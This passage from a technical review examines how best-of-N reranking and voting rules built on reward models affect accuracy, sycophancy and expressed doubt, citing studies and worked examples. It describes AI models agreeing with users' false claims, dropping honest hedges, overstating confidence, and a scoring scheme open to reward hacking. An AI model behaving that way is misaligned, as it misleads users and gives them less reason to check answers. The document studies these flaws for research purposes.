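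On the two tests for which the network had no training data, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The OASST reward score made the choice of answers worse on those tests, and the penalty only partly offset this. Even on GSM8K, choosing the most familiar answer without the reward score was almost as accurate as using both.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt specified a format for the final answer. In an example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without that format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The low accuracy on MATH-500 also suggests that the marking program may have counted some right answers as wrong. In Mirzaei's experiment, a Qwen model of similar size was right in 55.7% of single samples on that test. If formatting did affect the marking, a penalty on unusual formats would raise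 accuracy without improving the model's mathematics.

The penalty depends on what the network learns to predict. Replacing the reward model's internal activity with the output of a random network as the prediction target gave an accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 that never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of the original method. Larger predictor networks matched the reward model's activity more closely but led to slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted that activity well for unusual answers.

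A false answer can be as typical as a true one. On the bridge question, the network would probably rate a plain sentence giving 1932 and one giving 1937 as equally typical. The penalty would then remove strange answers that had scored highest by accident, but it would not correct a reward model that gave the user's false year a higher score than the true one.

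## How reward-model reranking affects sycophancy and expressed doubt

Reranking with a flawed reward model can make sycophancy more or less common than in single samples, depending on where the model ranks sycophantic answers and how many candidates the system draws. Reranking also changes how much doubt the returned answers express, because reward models often score hedged answers lower than unhedged ones.

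### A formula for any trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how best-of-N changes the rate of any trait, such as agreement with a user's false claim. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward model's scores, but this formula concerns selection alone. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let U be the answer's rank, meaning the share of single samples that score no higher. Their Theorem 3 states that

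rate after best-of-N - rate in single samples = N × Cov(g, U^(N-1))

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive here if answers with the trait tend to have a higher U^(N-1) than answers without it.

The proof, like the divergence formula for best-of-N, starts from the fact that selection multiplies the frequency of answers of rank U by N × U^(N-1), because any of the N candidates can win and the other N - 1 must all rank lower. The new rate of the trait is therefore the average of g × N × U^(N-1). Since N × U^(N-1) has an average of 1, subtracting the old rate leaves N times the covariance of g and U^(N-1). The proof assumes no ties for the top score, which a program can ensure by adding a tiny random amount to each score.

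As the number of candidates grows, the exponent makes the top of the ranking matter more and the rest matter less. With two candidates, U^(N-1) is 0.5 for an answer in the middle of the ranking and 0.99 for one at the 99th percentile, so the whole ranking matters. With 16 candidates, those values fall to 0.00003 and 0.86, so almost nothing below the top matters.

### Sycophancy that falls and then rises

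Suppose a reward model gives right answers to the bridge question a score of 5, plain answers that repeat the user's incorrect answer of 1932 a score of 1, and other errors a score of 0. Suppose also that 2% of all samples defend 1932 in polished, persuasive prose, and that these score 10. Reranking selects a polished defense of 1932 whenever a batch of N samples contains one, which has probability 1 - 0.98^N. It selects a right answer if the batch contains at least one and no polished defense of 1932, which has probability 0.98^N - 0.68^N.

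| Candidates (N) | Polished agreement | Plain agreement | All sycophantic answers | Right answers | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 53% | 55% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 8% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.2% | 28% | 72% | 6.4 |
| 64 | 73% | 0% | 73% | 27% | 8.6 |
| 256 | 99% | 0% | 99% | 0.6% | 10.0 |

Sycophancy falls to its lowest rate, 19%, at eight candidates and passes the single-sample rate at 40 candidates. With few candidates, the reward model is mostly choosing between right answers and plain agreement, and it scores right answers higher. With many, the batch almost certainly contains a polished defence of 1932 that can outscore them. In the formula, the covariance is -0.065 at N = 4, which gives an amplification of -26 percentage points. At N = 64 the covariance is only +0.0027, but multiplying by 64 gives +18 points.

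The average score rises with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. A developer who tested only 4 or 16 candidates would also find that reranking reduces sycophancy, but this does not hold with 64.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses such curves by comparing the highest-scoring right answers with the highest-scoring wrong ones. The top scores can belong mostly to wrong answers even if right answers score higher on average and both groups' scores follow normal distributions, provided that the wrong answers' scores vary more. For example, suppose right answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of the right answers but only 16% of the wrong ones score above 1. However, only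 0.003% of right answers score above 3, compared with 0.13% of wrong ones, so a wrong answer is about 40 times as likely as a right one to score that high.

The paper also proposes a rule that uses only the candidates' scores, not the right answers, to decide when to stop adding more. But it says the rule needs further study for cases where wrong answers score higher on average. Sycophancy could easily produce such cases.

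### Average scores and rankings

Shapira and colleagues show that light training against a reward model increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They trace this gap to the people who compare answers. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits these people's choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

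This average can be negative even if people usually prefer agreement. Suppose every correction scores 0, 90% of agreeing answers score 1, and the other 10% score -10. The formula then predicts that people prefer the agreeing answer in about 66% of comparisons, even though agreeing answers have an average score of -0.1. Light training would then slightly reduce agreement.

Best-of-N would do the opposite, because it uses only the order of the scores. The terrible answers lose whether they score -10 or -1. If 55% of single samples agree with the user, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 93% of the time. To predict the effect of reranking, a developer should therefore compare the ranks of agreeing and correcting answers, not their average scores.

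Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little effect on agreement if a model almost never agrees with false claims. Such rarity protects a reranking system only when N is small. On the bridge question, 2% of samples agreed with the false claim, but they supplied 73% of the answers at N = 64.

### Testing the prediction

In their first experiment, Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions and had the user either state a belief or challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

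The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

These figures may overstate the preference for agreement itself. The two instructions probably also changed the style of the responses, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or positive tone. In some of their prompts, the user also suggests the right answer. If the 30 to 40% figure includes those prompts, some of the agreeing responses deserved their higher scores.

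In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested best-of-N. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had scored higher on average. They then drew new responses from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, without instructing it to agree or correct, and returned the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell with N on the others.

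The same reward model's scores determined both how the prompts were divided and which responses won, so some match between the two was likely. The result is still informative because the scores used to divide the prompts came from artificial responses by other models, yet they predicted what would happen with ordinary candidates. The result also means that reranking reduced sycophancy on the larger group of prompts. The average scores correctly indicated the direction of the effect here, but they won't necessarily do so in general.

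The Llama model was more sycophantic after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, than before it. This result is not evidence about best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They designed the penalty for training, but they cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. On the bridge question, subtracting six points from every answer that gives 1932 would rank correct answers highest. Sycophancy would then be 11% at N = 4 and 0.1% at N = 16.

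Knowing when to apply the penalty is difficult. If the user had correctly suggested 1937, a system that penalised all agreement would rank right answers below the scattered errors. To penalise agreement only when the user is wrong, the system would have to tell reliably when that is, which is much of the original problem.

### The Claude 2 preference model

The best-known experiments on this question, from 2023, gave mixed results. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic in several kinds of task. They then studied the reward model (which they call a preference model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training data combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness.

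They drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected among up to 32 of them. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- *Answer sycophancy*, a change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer.
- *Mimicry sycophancy*, repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.
- *Feedback sycophancy*, judging an argument more kindly when the user likes it.

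Using the Claude 2 preference model to choose among sampled responses reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. This is evidence against the simple account that human preferences reward flattery, so any use of them makes a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues report no such reduction for feedback sycophancy and describe the overall effect as mixed.

Reranking could have reduced sycophancy further. Sharma and colleagues made a second version of the preference model by adding a short exchange before the text it scored, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Without any retraining, this version consistently selected less sycophantic responses than the original did. The original therefore ranked some sycophantic responses above less sycophantic ones in the same batch.

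Feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning. Mimicry fell under best-of-N, though with a different starting model and different prompts, so a result for one method does not carry over to the other.

### Hard misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues next tested 266 common misconceptions, which they sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The preference model scored a sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic response, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096, while the correction included no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time.

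Human judges had similar trouble. They tended to choose the corrections with explanations, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The judges could not look anything up, and they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

Sharma and colleagues told a helpful-only model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each misconception, and used best-of-N to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses the preference model selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that chose a truthful response whenever there was one.

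For 25% of these misconceptions, none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. For the other 75%, at least one was, but the preference model selected a truthful response only about a third of the time. Selection still reduced sycophancy overall compared with single samples from the same model. These figures don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would mislead users, because the researchers had instructed this one to do so.

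### Whether people reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using GPT-4 to label features of each response. People were more likely to choose truthful responses, but matching the user's views was also one of the best predictors of their choice. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%.

A later study by Meta suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and often justified. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly responses in three preference datasets validated the user. The share of comparisons in which the chosen response was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Most often, the two responses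 were equally validating.

The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena chose the more validating response more often, by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favored the less validating one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when training data contains many correct claims, rewarding agreement with them is justified but can still teach a reward model to favor agreement in general. Such a model would give misleading scores mainly when the user is wrong.

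### Newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of which were close to the best available. They took questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, kept only those for which the reward model scored the right answer highest, and then added a user's suggestion to each one.

| Reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions | Agreement with right suggestions |
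|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

All five reward models had ranked these answers correctly before the user made a suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer cannot explain the errors in the middle column. DeBERTa stands out because it dropped the right answer 40% of the time even when the user suggested that answer. Its scores seem to become unreliable whenever the prompt contains a suggestion, so its 63% may reflect that unreliability as well as a bias toward the user's suggestion.

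Fein and colleagues scored fixed answers and did not test how reranking changes sycophancy. If the scores depended only on which answer a candidate gave, a large batch would contain every answer and best-of-N would pick the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy on these questions would then approach 24% with the best of these reward models and 63% with the worst, whatever its rate in single samples. A model that agreed with 40% of wrong suggestions would become less sycophantic with Skywork-Qwen-8B and more sycophantic with DeBERTa. Real candidates also vary in wording, so a rare persuasive answer could push these rates higher.

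### The penalty for hedging

Fein and colleagues also added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and finally a plain wrong one. But all five reward models significantly preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

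Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same penalty in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They used an older OpenAssistant reward model to score responses to questions about capital cities, varying the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges -1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges means that the plain statement would be preferred to the hedge in 99.7% of comparisons.

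That reward model's scores penalised hedging heavily, but the data it was trained on showed only a slight preference against it. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the responses people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so people did not favour bold claims.

Reward models can also favour high confidence when an answer states it as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad. Leng and colleagues then studied the effects of training a model on such reward scores, rather than the effects of reranking.

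### Correcting one bias but not the other

Fein and colleagues tried to remove both biases by editing the reward models' internal activity. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and typically computes the score as a weighted sum of them. To find the part that represents hedging, they averaged these numbers over hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge. After scaling, this gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from each new answer:

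h′ = h - α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. At α = 1, the edited answer has no component left in that direction.

The correction worked well for hedging. The corrected reward models penalised hedged right answers less and preferred hedged wrong answers more often. They still preferred plain answers on questions they ranked correctly, but preferred hedged ones on questions they ranked incorrectly. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

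The same method failed for sycophancy. Whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. This is partly because adding a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" leaves the answer unchanged, so the difference between the two averages contains little except hedging. Agreement, however, is part of the answer, and it is good only when the user is right.

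The correction would still work despite that dependence if the reward model represented truth and agreement separately, but Fein and colleagues conclude that the two signals overlap. If an answer's truth raised one internal number and its agreement with the user raised another, deleting the second number would leave true answers ahead whether the user was right or wrong. But if agreement changes a pair of numbers by (1, 0) and truth changes them by (0.8, 0.6), deleting the first number removes the effect of agreement and also most of the evidence of truth.

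Such an overlap could arise if agreeing answers in the training data are often the better ones, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. The reward model would then learn to use agreement as a sign of quality.

Fein and colleagues also tested numerical calibration by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and checking whether the reward model preferred higher confidence for the questions it got right. The table shows the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated.

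| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. In those two, preferred confidence already carried some information about correctness, and the full correction removed much of it. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

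### Right answers without their doubts

A reward model that penalises hedging can remove honest doubt while improving accuracy. Suppose half of the right answers to the bridge question include a phrase such as "I'm not certain" and score 4 instead of 5, while all other scores stay the same. Best-of-N still returns a right answer 71% of the time with four candidates and 72% with 16, because hedged right answers still score higher than plain agreement and the other errors. But the hedged share of right answers falls from 50% in single samples to 37% with four candidates and 7% with 16.

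With 16 candidates, 95% of returned answers express no doubt, and 29% of those are wrong. Some loss of doubt is reasonable, since accuracy rises from 30% to 72%. But the selection rule would remove hedges in the same way on a question where reranking made accuracy worse, because the removal isn't based on better evidence.

Such phrases strongly affect whether readers rely on an answer. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the openings of AI answers to difficult questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of plain statements, roughly the same as for answers that expressed certainty, but looked up about 90% of hedged ones. Replacing a hedged answer with a plain one can therefore stop a user from checking, even if both give the same year.

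This loss of expressed doubt is hard to see in an accuracy test, which marks "1937" and "I think it was 1937, but I'm not certain" as equally right. To detect it, a developer would have to record how often the returned answers express doubt, and how often answers with and without doubt are right.

### Stated confidence after reranking

Selection can make stated confidence too high without changing accuracy. Suppose each sample has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally often and regardless of whether it is right. The average stated confidence in single samples is 70%, the same as the accuracy. If a reward model always gives higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence, the average rises to 78% with best-of-4 and almost 80% with best-of-16, while accuracy stays at 70%.

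*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves a more general result. It covers cases where a system must report at least a certain level of confidence but has a lower true chance of success. In these cases, best-of-N worsens calibration if reporting more confidence above that level never lowers the score. This happens even if the scores contain no random error, so making them more precise would not solve the problem.

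No published study appears to have measured the calibration of stated confidence before and after reranking with an ordinary reward model. Leng and colleagues measured calibration after training, and Fein and colleagues measured the reward models' own preferences. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) comes closest. It trains models to state accurate confidence, then uses that confidence in best-of-N and majority voting to try to improve accuracy and calibration. Its selection rule relies on confidence that the model has learned to calibrate, so the results do not show what happens when a reward model favours confident wording.

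A simple experiment could measure how reranking affects calibration. A researcher could ask for a stated confidence with every candidate answer, rerank the batch, and compare the calibration error of the winners with that of all the candidates. Repeating the test with the confidence statements removed before scoring would show how much of any change came from the reward model giving higher scores to answers that state high confidence.

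Removing those statements before scoring may also be a practical remedy. In one of Leng and colleagues' training methods, the reward model scores the answer without its stated confidence. A reranking system could do the same, then return the winning candidate with its original confidence attached. If reranking improved accuracy, that confidence might then be too low, and the developer would need to recalibrate it on questions with known answers.

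## Several selection rules tested on the same samples

Most of the experiments so far tested one selection rule at a time, each with its own models and questions, so one rule can look better than another only because its model was stronger or its questions were easier. To avoid this, researchers can sample the candidate answers once and apply every rule to them, as Mirzaei did for voting and self-judging.

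### Rising coverage, flat accuracy

In *Large Language Monkeys*, an early large experiment of this kind, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that selection rules stop improving long before coverage does. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama 3 models, using 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. They applied three rules to the samples: a majority vote, best-of-N with a public reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

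All three rules levelled off at around 100 samples. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the rule that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Many of the right answers were too rare to win a vote. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time is almost certain to appear among 10,000 samples, but it gets only about 1% of the votes. A reward model could still pick it, but would have to score it above about 9,900 other samples.

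Brown and colleagues also checked whether the model's correct answers were lucky. They read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K problems and judged over 90% of them valid. On problems that the model solved in at most 10% of samples, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem with a faulty answer key. A good verifier would therefore have had sound reasoning to find. They did not read the chains for MATH problems, where a model given 10,000 attempts may guess some short answers correctly.

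### Voting against best-of-N

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared voting with more elaborate methods on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. They drew 100 samples per question from reasoning models, such as smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 256 from general models such as Llama-3.3-70B. For best-of-N, the model that wrote the candidate answers also gave each one three scores between -100 and 100, which the researchers averaged. They also tested sequential revision, in which the model criticises its last answer and writes a new one.

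With two of the DeepSeek-based models, majority voting beat almost all the other methods, including best-of-N and sequential revision. With Llama-3.3-70B, some methods occasionally beat voting. Wang and colleagues show the margins only in graphs, and they ran sequential revision only once because it takes so much compute. Revision also produces new answers, so comparing it with voting does not test the selection rule alone. Small gaps on AIME mean little, since each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

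Best-of-N did much better in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which used separate models to score candidates from Llama-3.3-70B.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Best reward model | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| Best language model as judge | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
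| Five most accurate reward models | 95.4% | 64.1% | 87.3% |

The best reward model beat the vote by 7 to 11 points. This comparison favours scoring, because identifying the best reward model requires questions with known answers. Scoring each candidate five times with the same reward model but different prompts lowered accuracy on two of the three tests, whereas combining five reward models raised it on all three.

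The main difference between the two studies is probably who does the scoring. *LLMs as a Jury* measured how much of the possible gain from better selection each method achieved. A model that scored its own candidates achieved almost none of that gain on any test and sometimes made the results worse, while a panel of other models achieved all of it on AIME 2024.

The comparison also depends on how many samples are right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* describes voting as near-perfect when most samples are right, which leaves a verifier nothing to add, and as no better than a random choice when most are wrong. Even then, voting can still beat a random choice if the wrong answers are scattered.

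### One extreme score

One high-scoring wrong answer can win under best-of-N but lose a weighted vote. Suppose there are eight answers to the bridge question. Three give the right year, 1937, and score 5 each. Four give the user's year, 1932, and score 1 each. One gives 1941, cites an invented source and scores 10. Best-of-N picks 1941, but a vote weighted by score picks 1937, whose scores add up to 15.

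| Rule | 1937 | 1932 | 1941 | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 4 votes | 1 vote | 1932 |
| Best-of-N | Top score 5 | Top score 1 | Top score 10 | 1941 |
| Weighted vote | Total 15 | Total 4 | Total 10 | 1937 |

The weighted vote gets the right answer here because three good scores add up to more than one extreme score. If the 1941 answer had scored 16, it would have won under the weighted vote too.

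In the earlier example where 2% of samples defended 1932 in polished prose, best-of-64 returned the false year 73% of the time. A weighted vote over the same 64 candidates would return 1937 about 98% of the time, because polished defences of 1932 are too rare to raise its total score above that of 1937.

A common wrong answer with middling scores causes the opposite problem. Suppose there are no extreme scores, 1937 still scores 5, and 1932 scores 3. In 100 typical samples, 1932 gets 55 × 3 = 165 points and 1937 gets 30 × 5 = 150, so a weighted vote over a large batch usually returns 1932, the wrong year. Best-of-N would return 1937 whenever the batch contained it. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, a weighted vote remains suboptimal however many samples it uses, even with an accurate reward model.

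A weighted vote also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, which the Bradley–Terry formula leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 6 from every score in the table would not affect best-of-N, but it would change the totals to -3 for 1937, -20 for 1932 and 4 for 1941. The weighted vote would then return 1941, because each extra vote with a negative score lowers an answer's total.

*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calibrates response scores on questions with known answers before using them to weight votes. On identical responses and scores, a vote weighted by the raw scores did better than both majority voting and best-of-N, and the calibrated version matched that result with less computation.

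### Voting among the winners

Another hybrid uses only the order of the scores. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) starts with N scored candidates and draws a small group of m at random, putting each candidate back after drawing it. It records the group's highest-scoring answer, repeats the draw about 10,000 times, and returns the answer recorded most often.

In groups of three drawn from the batch of eight, 1937 wins 54% of the time, 1941 wins 33% and 1932 wins 13%. The method therefore returns 1937, and would even if the 1941 answer had scored 1,000. The groups must be small, because if the group size m equals the batch size N, the top-scoring candidate appears in at least about 63% of the groups and wins each of them, so the method gives the same answer as best-of-N. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top-scoring candidate appears in only 8% of the groups.

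Rakhsha and colleagues compared four rules on 128 candidates per question from Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward model of the same size:

| Rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.4% | 65.6% | 52.5% | 80.4% | 76.2% |
| Best-of-N | 64.0% | 66.1% | 49.0% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
| Weighted vote | 67.5% | 64.4% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 54.9% |
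| Majority of the bests | 70.0% | 69.3% | 56.5% | 82.9% | 77.4% |

The paper's method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and test. On CommonsenseQA, the weighted vote was 21 points less accurate than a plain vote. Negative scores could explain the gap, because the weighted vote added up raw scores.

Like a plain vote, the new method makes the result more consistent whether or not it is right. If each group in the polished-prose example held 64 candidates from a much larger pool, 1932 would win 73% of the groups, and the vote across groups would almost certainly pick 1932. Rakhsha and colleagues note that ordinary best-of-N can still be right by chance on such questions.

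### Other hybrids

Developers can also reserve the reward model for close votes. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) describes a rule that returns the majority answer unless the vote is uncertain. When it is, a reward model scores every step of each solution, and the rule returns the solution whose weakest step scores highest. On the bridge question, an agreement rate of about 55% might well trigger this second stage. If the user's remark led nearly every sample to give 1932, the system would not use the reward model at all. In the paper's experiments, adding votes to the reward scores brought no further gain in two settings where voting was much weaker than the reward model.

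A simpler hybrid discards the low-scoring candidates and takes a plain vote among the rest. In the batch of eight, the top half contains three votes for 1937 and one for 1941. Wang and colleagues compared this rule with others, using the model's own scores. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) tested a similar filter based on the model's own token probabilities, with 160 votes per method. The filter raised accuracy by about half a point in three sets of samples but did not raise it in the fourth, which came from a model with full reinforcement learning and had the most strongly correlated errors.

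Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking program to choose among the distinct answers. It uses five features of each answer:

- The answer's length.
- Its number of votes relative to the leading answer.
- How close its meaning is to the average of all the answers.
- Whether any step in its reasoning strays from the rest.
- How many intermediate steps its chains of reasoning have in common.

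The ranker was trained on questions with known answers and rewarded for placing right answers above wrong ones. With 99 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, it improved on the accuracy of a plain vote by 6.8% on PopQA, 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 50% would rise by 1.8 to 4 points. On PopQA, whose questions cover obscure people and things, the ranker needed only 18 samples to beat a vote over 99. Rankers trained on the factual tests did much worse on mathematics.

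The marking scheme for the factual tests leaves room for reward hacking. Marina and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the correct one, so "1932 or 1937" would pass on the bridge question. Answer length was one of the two most useful features on these tests. The ranker may have learned that short, clean answers are usually right, as the researchers intended, or that longer answers are more likely to include the correct phrase, but the researchers did not test which.

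Marina and colleagues also tried returning the single response with the highest *stable rank*, a measure of how varied the model's internal activity is. This method sometimes became less accurate as they added samples. They attribute the decline to outliers, since an elaborate wrong response can score very high, and the method doesn't take a vote among the responses that could outweigh it.

Some hybrid rules need no known answers. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) gives longer chains of reasoning less weight, because wrong answers tend to come after longer reasoning. Its program learns the size of this reduction by treating the majority answer to each question as correct. If most samples repeat a false claim after short reasoning, the program would therefore learn to give short reasoning even more weight.

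In one test, they drew 20 responses per problem and applied the rules to every subset of three to ten responses. The length-weighted vote had the highest average accuracy at every size for both models. Their largest average gain over plain voting, 5.7 points, is weaker evidence because it comes from a different test, for which they copied the voting results from another paper instead of running both rules on the same samples.

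### Calibration on shared candidates

*Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard, 2026) measured accuracy and calibration. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The researchers compared a majority vote, best-of-N selection by the model's own average log-probability, and several weighted votes. The table shows the average changes when the number of candidates increased from three to 16.

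| Rule | Change in accuracy | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | +1.1 points | -5.1 points |
| Majority vote | +2.8 points | -7.7 points |
| Vote weighted by confidence rank | +3.5 points | -7.8 points |

These figures do not show which rule returns the most honest answers, because each rule defines confidence differently. Majority voting uses the agreement rate, while best-of-N uses a typical token probability in the chosen response. Some of the improvement for voting is also automatic, because three votes overstate agreement more than 16 do. Even with 16 candidates, answers with at least 75% agreement were right only about 67% of the time.

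*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found the opposite for groups of different annotators, both human and AI: the winning answer's share of the votes tends to understate its accuracy. Suppose 25 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right 85% of the time, but its average share of the votes is only 62%. Samples from one model share errors, so a developer can't assume that the agreement rate among them also understates accuracy.

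### All four kinds of rule on the same candidates

*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) compared all four kinds of rule on questions about cause and effect. Many of these questions have several right answers, which can split the vote. If a model is right 60% of the time but divides its right answers equally among four options, each gets 15%. If the other 40% all goes to a single wrong answer, that answer wins almost every vote over many samples.

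The researchers fixed the candidate answers in advance and gave no rule access to the answer key. Their verifier is a program that checks each answer against the rules of causal reasoning, and the answers it selected were right 42.1% of the time. It beat a majority vote by 11.3 points, a reward model by 11.6, the model's own confidence by 12.1 and a language-model judge by 14.8. A much larger judge, with 72 billion parameters, only matched the majority vote.

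On this test, the verifier and the final marking applied the same criterion, which gave the verifier an advantage. It also did best where the two were separate. On logic puzzles about four people who each always lie or always tell the truth, accuracy was 63% with the verifier and 26% with voting.

In 576 batches that contained a right answer, Vaidya and colleagues found that the verifier corrected 197 of the vote's errors and introduced 54 new ones. They did not measure whether the returned answers were more sycophantic or expressed less doubt.

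Few of the other comparisons measured anything close to honesty:

| Study | Measured besides accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Coverage, and whether the reasoning behind right answers was valid |
| Wang and colleagues | Hedging in single samples, but not in returned answers |
| *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* | How often verifiers accepted wrong answers |
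| Rakhsha and colleagues | No honesty measure |
| Marina and colleagues | Number of samples needed, but no honesty measure |
| Parascandolo and colleagues | No honesty measure |
| Olvera and colleagues | Calibration |
| Vaidya and colleagues | Errors corrected and introduced |

Wang and colleagues found that words such as "perhaps" and "might" were more common in wrong responses than in right ones. Preferring responses with fewer hedges might therefore improve accuracy, but it would also reduce honest expressions of doubt, as reward models that penalise hedging do.

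They also trained a simple program to predict correctness from such words and others like "wait". It achieved F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for two models, where F1 combines the share of responses labelled correct that are correct with the share of correct responses that are labelled correct. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program that labelled every response correct would also score 0.86 if 76% of them were correct.

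### The missing experiment

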